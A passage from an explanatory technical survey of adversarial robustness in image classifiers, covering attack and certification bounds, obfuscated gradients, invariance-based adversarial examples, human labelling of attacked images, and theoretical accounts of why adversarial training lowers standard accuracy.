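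Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so a network may get it wrong because information is missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images on a larger black background so that no part disappeared. An ordinary network trained on these images still classified only 6.6% correctly under the worst change.

### Attacks and certificates for norm balls

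No program can try every point in a norm ball, but testers can bound the true robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that the network fails on that image. Certificates, which prove that no change within the ball alters the network's answer, give a lower bound.

The four-pixel logistic model from the section on adversarial training had a margin of 1.0, and the worst change of size ε lowered it by 5ε. So no change with ε below 0.2 can alter the model's answer, and the sign attack succeeds for any ε above 0.2. The provable limit and the attack's limit are the same because the model is linear. For deep networks there is usually a gap between them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe the provable bounds as much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

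Most evaluations therefore rely on attacks, preferably of several kinds. Tramèr and Boneh ran gradient attacks with 100 steps, from 40 random starts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. They also used attacks that search for the smallest harmful change, and decision-based attacks, which use only the network's answers.

An image should count as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. Suppose one attack fools a network on 30 of 100 images, and a second fools it on 25, including 10 that the first one missed. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%, although accuracy is 70% under the first attack alone and 75% under the second alone.

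### Gradients that mislead the attack

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on useless gradients. They developed attacks that got around the problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes:

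- The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values.
- The defence randomly changes the network or the input, so the gradient varies between runs.
- The defence passes its output through a network many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

Ordinary adversarial training can also produce misleading gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, and it learned the same kind of thresholds as Mądry and colleagues' network. Its robustness within the ℓ∞ ball is real, because no attack in the ball can push a blank pixel past the threshold.

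An ℓ2 attack of size 2 can turn the same pixel fully black, but the gradient for a blank pixel is zero, so it does not indicate that this would help the attack. The network therefore resisted gradient attacks in the ℓ2 norm, but decision-based attacks fooled it.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) considers it a strong indication of obfuscated gradients if attacks without access to the network's internals succeed and attacks with full access fail. An attacker with full access could ignore the extra information, so full access should never make an attack weaker.

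The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize the practice of clearing a defence of gradient obfuscation because it shows none of five common signs. The signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network, so a tester still has to design an attack for the specific defence.

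### Whether one invariance brings another

Engstrom and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained networks on shifts and rotations that the training had not included:

| Network | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
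| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the network far more sensitive to shifts and had almost no effect on its sensitivity to rotations. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the worst combination of shift and rotation by three points, but accuracy was still far too low to be useful. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) reports a related failure, in which networks trained on images containing mainly the features that survive norm attacks gained no robustness to spatial changes.

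In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found that training networks on wider ranges of rotation made their answers more stable under rotation but less stable under ℓ∞ attacks. Training other networks on larger ℓ∞ attacks had the opposite effect. They measured how often a network's answer stayed the same after a random rotation or shift, which is an easier test than the worst case. They tested this on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

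Tramèr and Boneh explain such conflicts with artificial data in which different kinds of change to an input damage different evidence for its label. Suppose each input has 10,001 numbers and a label of +1 or −1. The first number usually equals the label. Each of the others is noise with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of these 10,000 numbers has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

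| Attack | Effect on the first number | Effect on the total of the others |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: up to 0.04 on every number | Too small to matter | Moves it by up to 400, enough to reverse it |
| ℓ1: changes that add up to at most 2 | Can turn +1 into −1 | Moves it by at most 2 |

A classifier that uses the first number resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses the total resists the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for these data has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ and spatial changes, because a shift can hide the one informative pixel among the others. They caution that real data are far more complex, so the conflict may not be inevitable in practice.

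A second explanation concerns the distance between classes. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) considered two grey images that differ only in the colour of a single dot, which is white in one and black in the other. A network without built-in symmetry can compare the images at the dot's pixel, so fooling it takes an ℓ2 change of about 1. A linear classifier that treats all shifts alike must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness. With d pixels, changing each by 1/d is enough to cancel the dot, which is an ℓ2 change of 1/√d, or about 0.036 for 784 pixels.

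They proved that very wide shift-invariant convolutional networks learn the same boundary under certain assumptions, and real networks behaved similarly. However, a classifier with a curved boundary could avoid this weakness. It could ignore shifts and still withstand any ℓ2 change smaller than about 0.7, because every white-dot image is at least √2 away from every black-dot image, wherever the dots are.

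On MNIST, Singla and colleagues varied one setting of a small network so that the share of answers unaffected by a random shift ranged from about 15% to 98%. The networks with more shift invariance were less robust to norm attacks. But the effect reversed on artificial data made of sine waves, where shifting an example adds no new directions to the data. With 50 examples per class, fooling the shift-invariant network took an average ℓ2 change of 0.27, compared with 0.13 for the network without built-in symmetry. Whether shift invariance conflicts with robustness therefore depends on the data, so a tester has to measure both.

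### Training for several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of change. For each image, Tramèr and Boneh ran an attack of each kind and trained on the one with the higher loss. The second column below gives the lower of the two accuracies that specialized networks reached, which is the best result possible if the two kinds don't conflict. For the last column, the attacker could mix the two kinds, for example by using half of the allowed rotation and shift and half of the allowed pixel change.

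| Images and changes | Best without conflict | Either change | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Jointly trained networks scored 5 to 8 points below the ideal, but far above networks trained on only one kind of change. The ℓ∞-trained networks scored 0.2% on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ change or a rotation and shift. Combining pixel noise with a rotation and shift did much more damage than combining two norms. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage against linear classifiers, and it gave little advantage against the CIFAR-10 network. Testing each kind of change separately can therefore miss a serious weakness to combinations.

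Joint training on three norms gave worse results. An MNIST network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks seemed robust to all three, but its accuracy was only 52% when the test included decision-based attacks. The network had again learned thresholds, which lowered the training loss for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks by hiding the gradient.

The order of training also matters. Kamath and colleagues found that training a network for one invariance and then the other made it lose much of the first. They got a better balance by applying attacks to randomly transformed images and gradually making both the attacks and the transformations larger. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between kinds of change was critical, but its best network still did worse than specialized networks in all but one setting.

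### When the correct answer changes and the network's does not

All the tests so far assume that the original label remains correct. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied invariance-based adversarial examples, which they define as altered inputs for which the correct answer has changed but the network's response has not.

To find such images, they built a network that can run backwards. Its last layer contains as many numbers as the image, but only 1,000 of them determine the probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took those 1,000 numbers from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the same probabilities as the first. The network's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to the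 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18. They also used a gradient search to find images of this kind for an ordinary ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance partly to the usual training loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, the network can lower the loss further without using the rest of the evidence. Ordinary training can therefore produce excessive invariance even without adversarial examples.

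Their definition places no limit on the size of the change, so the fault is trivial to find if the test checks only the network's final answer. Any ordinary 8 that the network mistakes for a 3 counts as an altered 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore looked for changes that alter the true label but stay inside the norm balls that defences are supposed to cover.

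### Making the images and asking people

For each of 100 MNIST test digits, Tramèr and colleagues used a program to find a training digit of another class that resembled it after a small rotation, shift, shear or change of size. To make an ℓ∞ example, the program moved each pixel value of the original towards that of the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For a second set, it instead limited the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 measure). It grouped the differing pixels into regions, tried combinations of regions, and used a generative model to choose a convincing result. The successful examples in this set differed from the originals by about 26 pixels on average.

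One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unedited. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change | Made by | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| ℓ0 | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
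| ℓ∞, up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The usual MNIST radius is 0.3, so even the standard benchmark includes images whose correct label has changed. The success rates are minimum estimates of how often such an image exists, since a better search or a more skilled editor might find more of them.

The next question was how often networks agreed with people on the program's examples that had changed people's answers:

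| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, up to 0.3 | ℓ∞, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks of size 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Each figure is based on fewer than 100 images, but the ordinary network did best in every column. Agreement was higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter the network's answer as well.

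### Larger training radii

Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks on ℓ∞ attacks with radii from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the radius grew, and even those trained at radii under 0.1 agreed less often than the ordinary network. The unwanted invariance also extended further beyond the training radius than the intended invariance did. A network trained at 0.3 kept the original label for 92% of digits under a gradient attack of that size, but for only 7% under an attack of size 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an ordinary one to keep its old answer when a change of size 0.3 or more had altered the true label.

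A network with certified robustness can still be too invariant. One MNIST network was proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 examples with changes of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but some of the changes it covers alter the digit's true label.

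Such a network can still have high standard accuracy if the data contain an easy substitute for the real evidence. In a simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' explanation, each input has two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign determines the correct label. The second is +1 or −1 and nearly always matches the label in the cleaned-up training and test data, but not elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second number gives the same answer under every ℓ∞ change smaller than 1. But changing the first number by slightly more than ½ can reverse the correct label, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

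MNIST contains centred, straightened digits, so it may have many such substitutes. For example, the number of dark pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, although it would be of little use for handwriting in general.

The older methods can help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits first rotated and shifted slightly, then attacked within an ℓ∞ ball. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on the attacks alone did, probably because the known transformations made the substitutes less reliable. But for large radii, they agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

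A better norm would not completely remove the problem. Suppose a distance always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. A classifier could then label any image correctly by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

### Training on label-changing examples

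If a network keeps its old answer on these images, one could train it on them with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this with 500 MNIST examples from Tramèr and colleagues' program. Ten people labelled the examples. For comparison, the team also trained on the program's labels, but these turned out to be unreliable. The last column below shows agreement with people on the handmade examples from the 2020 study.

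| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3 | Label-changing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing with program's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

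The first two rows again show that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. Training on the two kinds of example one after the other damaged robustness to the ℓ∞ attack, while training on both together gave the best balance. Compared with adversarial training alone, joint training gained 13 points on the label-changing examples and lost 10 under attack. The robustness tests used only about 100 images each, so small differences between rows mean little. The labels also mattered a lot, since using the program's labels made both kinds of robustness worse.

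### What people see in attacked photographs

People can misread images produced by standard attacks, not only handmade digits. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their most robust network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average on the attacked images, and each did at least 21% worse than on the originals.

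The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently made the image look like another class. In the others, the original object had become unrecognizable.

The 727 invalid images limit how high robust accuracy can usefully go. A classifier that misclassified only these, out of 10,000 test images, would score about 93%. The average person would score about 90%, assuming people would correctly read all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. To score much higher, a classifier would have to keep giving labels that people can no longer see in the images, which is excessive invariance. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images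 from the benchmark, which would raise their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for the average person to 96.5%.

The estimated human score is close to the 90% at which they predict further scaling will stop helping, but both numbers are uncertain. The human score comes from only three researchers, and their mistakes on the tiny originals show that some images were hard to read before any attack. The attacks also targeted one network. Attacking another network would produce different images, so people must label a new set for each network before a tester can say how many of its apparent errors are real.

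## Why accuracy can fall

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas virtual examples usually raised it. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture, and only two of the robust networks were more accurate, both by less than half a point. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 networks in the category for ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 to 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 networks in the category for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

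In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks raised accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but that with more data, adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. The drop contradicts a popular view they describe, that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation. On that view, accuracy should rise because the norm ball contains changes that any good model should ignore, and the worst change gives the most instructive copy of a training example.

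### When invariance costs nothing

The same image can have different correct labels. For example, a sloppily written digit is sometimes a 3 and sometimes an 8. The most accurate classifier gives each input its most probable label.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml showed that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, worst-case training need not reduce performance if all the label probabilities stay constant throughout S(x). To preserve accuracy, it is enough for the most probable label to stay the same. The most accurate classifier then gives the same answer under every allowed change, so it also has the lowest possible worst-case error.

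Accuracy can fall if the most probable label changes within S(x). Suppose two equally common images, A and B, are within ε of each other. A is a 3 in 90% of cases and B is a 3 in 20%, and otherwise each is an 8.

| Answers | Standard error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| "3" for A, "8" for B | 15% | 100% |
| "3" for both | 45% | 45% |
| "8" for both | 55% | 55% |

The most accurate classifier is always wrong under attack, because the attacker can always switch to the image that it misclassifies. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits this kind of error into natural (standard) error, which is 15% here, and boundary error, which is the other 85%. Minimizing worst-case error means answering "3" for both images, which triples the standard error to 45%, and more data or a larger model would not prevent this increase.

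*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes this kind of loss to the objective, which assumes the correct answer stays constant around x. It proposes an objective that lets the model's output change where the correct answer changes. It notes that accuracy can still fall when training data are limited.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = 3/√d.

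With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign matches the label unless noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it matches about 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature towards the other class. The average of these features then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The attack is too small to reverse the sign of the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

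Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this task. A standard accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The bound follows from two rates:

- A is how often the classifier follows the strong feature when the weak features come from the other class.
- B is how often it answers against both when they agree.

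Let A be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when it disagrees with the weak ones, and B the probability that it answers against both when they agree. On ordinary inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 5% of the time, and the weak ones are then right, so the standard error is 0.05A + 0.95B. The attack makes all the weak features look as if they came from the wrong class. The classifier can then be right only by following a correct strong feature or by answering against both, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95A + 0.05B. Robust accuracy is therefore never more than 19 times the standard error.

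The example violates the condition under which robustness doesn't reduce accuracy, because an attack within the ball can reverse the most probable label. For a typical input with the label +1, the weak features favour +1 by odds of about e¹⁸ to 1. The attack shifts their distribution exactly onto that of the other class, so they then favour −1 by the same odds, and the strong feature's odds of 19 to 1 hardly matter. This happens even though the change to each feature is tiny compared with the noise.

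Tsipras and colleagues tested this on real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also made a classifier robust without any attacks, by training it normally on only the well-correlated pixels. Adding the other pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

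One objection is that people recognize objects accurately and ignore tiny changes, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore, and that making such a model robust would remove that advantage. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the average person correctly classifies about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that people are not perfectly robust either.

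### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in real image tasks. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. If two images are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them can't overlap.

| Images | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Attack radius ε |
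|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two collections. All the distances are at least three times the radius.

They also proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an image of a cat is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from the set of cat images and more than r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, the measured distance of 0.212 would give a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual radius.

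The theorem is correct, but its condition must hold for all possible images of each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if images of different classes do lie close together, they are too rare to appear in the test sets.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues correctly point out that the classes in this task overlap, so their theorem doesn't apply. But the same measurement on a sample would not reveal the overlap, because with 10,000 noisy features, two examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one. In a sample of 50,000, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between examples of different classes would typically be more than 4, or about 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. The sample would look far better separated than CIFAR-10,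 although no classifier can have both 99% accuracy and robust accuracy above 19%.

The ℓ∞ distance is also a weak measure of similarity. Shifting a sharp-edged digit by one pixel moves it farther than the smallest distance between two MNIST digits of different classes. The ball can contain images that people would label differently from the image at its center, even when no dataset image of another class is nearby. Tramèr and colleagues found this on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the balls around the measured digits don't overlap.

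The measurements rule out a simpler explanation, that the balls around training images of different classes overlap, so that some points would need two different labels. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) also assumes that the classes are separated. It finds that a network of reasonable size can reach 100% robust accuracy on its training data, which leaves unexplained why robustness doesn't carry over to new images.

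### Correct copies that mislead

Accuracy can fall even if every altered copy has the right label and the model can represent the right answer. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) with a regression on three numbers. In one version of their example, the correct answer is x₁ + x₃, and x₂ is irrelevant. The model has one weight for each number, and training selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data.

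The single training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. The input (1, 1, 0) also has the answer 1, so it can serve as a label-preserving copy. In the test inputs, the three numbers vary independently around zero. The variance of x₁ is 1 and the variance of x₂ is 9.

| Training inputs | Learned rule | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | x₃ | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ | 2.5 |
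| (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | x₁ + x₃ | 0 |

Without the copy, the model gives x₁ a weight of 0 and has an error of 1. The copy forces the weights of x₁ and x₂ to add up to 1, and the smallest-squares rule divides this total equally. The weight of x₁ improves to ½, but the irrelevant x₂ also gets a weight of ½. Because x₂ varies so much in the test inputs, its new weight adds more error than the better weight of x₁ removes. Adding another correct copy, (1, 0, 0), corrects the weights to 1 and 0 and removes the error.

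The damage depends on a mismatch between what the training method minimizes and what determines test error. If x₁ and x₂ had the same variance, the first copy would reduce the error from 1 to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove more generally that copies can't raise the standard error in this kind of regression if the input has equal variance in all directions, or if the originals and copies together determine every weight.

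A second example uses a curve instead of weights. The true function is a staircase, and a smooth curve through a few training points is nearly a straight line, which fits most of the data well. Adding copies slightly to the left and right of each point, at the same height, forces the curve to be flat there. The staircase is flat there too, so the copies are correct. But with so few training points, a smooth curve that is flat at each one swings far from the staircase where points are scarce.

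These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that copies reduce variance, because the copy in the regression, like an adversarial example, is unrepresentative of the test inputs.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training reduced standard accuracy less when they used more labelled images. The choice of S(x) also mattered. Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞ training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points, whereas training another network on the worst of ten rotations and shifts raised it slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. This comparison doesn't show whether training on the norm ball lowers accuracy because it imposes the wrong invariance or only because it needs more data, since the ball covers 3,072 directions and the rotations and shifts have only three parameters.

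*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a shortage of data can severely limit robust accuracy. It constructs a family of tasks that share one fragile feature, whose sign always gives the label. Each task also has robust features that determine the label, but by a rule that differs between tasks. For every task, a perfectly robust classifier exists, and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with perfect standard accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family. So although separation between classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it from the available examples.

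### Models that are too simple

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a task on which the trade-off comes entirely from the model. Each input is a list of n numbers, and each number independently equals the label, +1 or −1, with 51% probability. The attacker can change every number by up to ½.

With n = 40,000, the sum of the numbers has a mean of 800 times the label and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. The attack can move the sum by 20,000, which always reverses the sign. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and keeps its full accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network learned thresholds that serve a similar purpose.

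Linear classifiers can't round, so making them more robust lowers their accuracy. A classifier that uses one number is 51% accurate with or without the attack. One that adds up three numbers has a standard accuracy of 51.5%, but under attack it is correct only when all three are right, which happens 13% of the time. Using more numbers continues to raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

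Rounding is a simple fix, but Nakkiran also describes a task with no simple fix. One input number encodes the answer so faintly that an attack can erase it. The other numbers also determine the answer, but only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the faint number, while a robust one has to compute that function. For accuracy to fall in practice, the function only has to be too hard for the networks in use.

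Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains the usual loss of accuracy, because deep networks can fit even randomly labelled training data. But fitting a finite set of images is easier than representing the right function around every possible image. Size mattered in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, in which adversarial training reduced standard accuracy more in a narrow network than in a wide one.

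### Two theorems from 2026

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) removes the limit on capacity by allowing every possible classifier. For two classes and unlimited data, it compares the boundary that minimizes worst-case error with the boundary of the most accurate classifier. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The result holds for any norm but requires the probabilities of the two classes to diverge steadily on either side of the boundary.

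The theorem limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't directly limit how many errors this causes. Near the most accurate boundary, the two labels are almost equally probable, so choosing the less probable one raises the error rate only slightly. Moving a smooth boundary by a small distance h adds an error roughly proportional to h², because the width of the strip where the predicted label changes and the average increase in error probability within it both grow roughly in proportion to h. For small ε, the loss of accuracy should therefore be of order ε² for smooth boundaries and at most of order ε for those with corners.

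This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the theorem fixes the task and then lets ε shrink. In their task, the damaging radius is 6/√d, which shrinks as the number of features grows, so a radius that sounds small may still be large for the task. The constants of Morris and colleagues can also grow with the number of input dimensions. Their result for finite data requires more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is now the number of dimensions. With only ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁵ examples. The theorem shows that flexibility and unlimited data make the loss of accuracy small when ε is small enough, but it gives no useful estimate for photographs.

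*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a loss of accuracy can persist even with unlimited data. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and the linear version simplifies how they combine parts of their input. In this paper, the model receives labelled examples of a new task along with the item to classify, and it adapts to the task without changing its parameters. The two classes in each task are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite means.

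In suitable coordinates, the most accurate classifier gives each feature a weight of μ/λ, where μ is the feature's mean for the class +1 and λ is its variance. The most robust classifier against ℓ2 attacks uses μ/(λ + τ), where τ grows with the attack radius. Adding τ matters most for features with a small variance. These features are reliable on ordinary inputs, but their means may be small enough for an attack to cancel.

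For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. An attack of size 0.63 corresponds to τ = 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.5 and 12.5 | 99.6% | 41.6% |
| Most robust | 0.40 and 0.48 | 90.2% | 79.0% |

If both variances were equal, τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave every answer unchanged. Kumano proves that, with unlimited tasks and examples, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy if and only if the features that carry information have at least two different variances. The case of equal variances also shows that the condition for no loss of accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, because the most probable label still changes close to the boundary even though the best boundary doesn't move.

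Separately, Kumano proves that for high-dimensional tasks with a fixed allowance for extra error, one labelled example is enough for standard accuracy, while robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions.

Adversarial training lowered the transformers' standard accuracy on pairs of image classes they had not seen in training, from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The drop on Caltech-256 was no larger than the variation between runs. These transformers used the usual form of attention, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

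### Telling the causes apart

These results suggest three causes of lost accuracy: enforcing the wrong invariance, too little data and too weak a model. If one trains ordinary and adversarial networks side by side with more data or greater capacity, the results should differ depending on the cause.

| Cause | With more data | With a larger model | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invariance | Loss remains | Loss remains | Removing fragile features lowers accuracy even in ordinary training |
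| Too few data | Loss shrinks | Little change | Much better results on training images than on new ones |
| Too weak a model | Loss remains | Loss shrinks | Poor results even on training images |

More data may not shrink the loss of accuracy immediately. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, a concurrent analysis by Min and colleagues found that for small perturbations, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. For perturbations large enough to change the correct answer, it never disappears. This could explain why Tsipras and colleagues saw a loss appear as data increased, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw it shrink. Testing the effect of more data therefore requires training sets of several sizes, not just two.

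People labeling the attacked images can notice when an attack has changed the object itself, which is one form of wrong invariance, but they would miss the form in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the change is too faint to see yet reverses the most probable label. The MNIST experiment by Tsipras and colleagues is a better test for that second form. They trained an ordinary classifier with and without the weakly correlated pixels. If accuracy drops without those pixels and more data do not restore it, the pixels carry information that a robust classifier can't use.

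Experiments on CIFAR-10 provide evidence for all three causes. The adversarially trained network of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The network was large enough to fit its training images, so these gaps suggest too few data. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting, narrowed both gaps. But a good fit to the training images doesn't rule out wrong invariance, because a flexible network could also fit a well-separated sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Wider networks did better in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that capacity also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images were unrecognizable, which shows that requiring the same label throughout the ball is sometimes the wrong invariance.

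Much of the original loss was avoidable, since Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a standard accuracy 6.6 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added synthetic images and how much from capacity, because the later network also used far more computation. The remaining loss is also larger than it appears when measured against RobustBench's ordinary network, which reaches 94.8%, since the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5%. Measuring the loss properly would require training an ordinary network of the same design on the same synthetic images.

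## Ways to lose less accuracy

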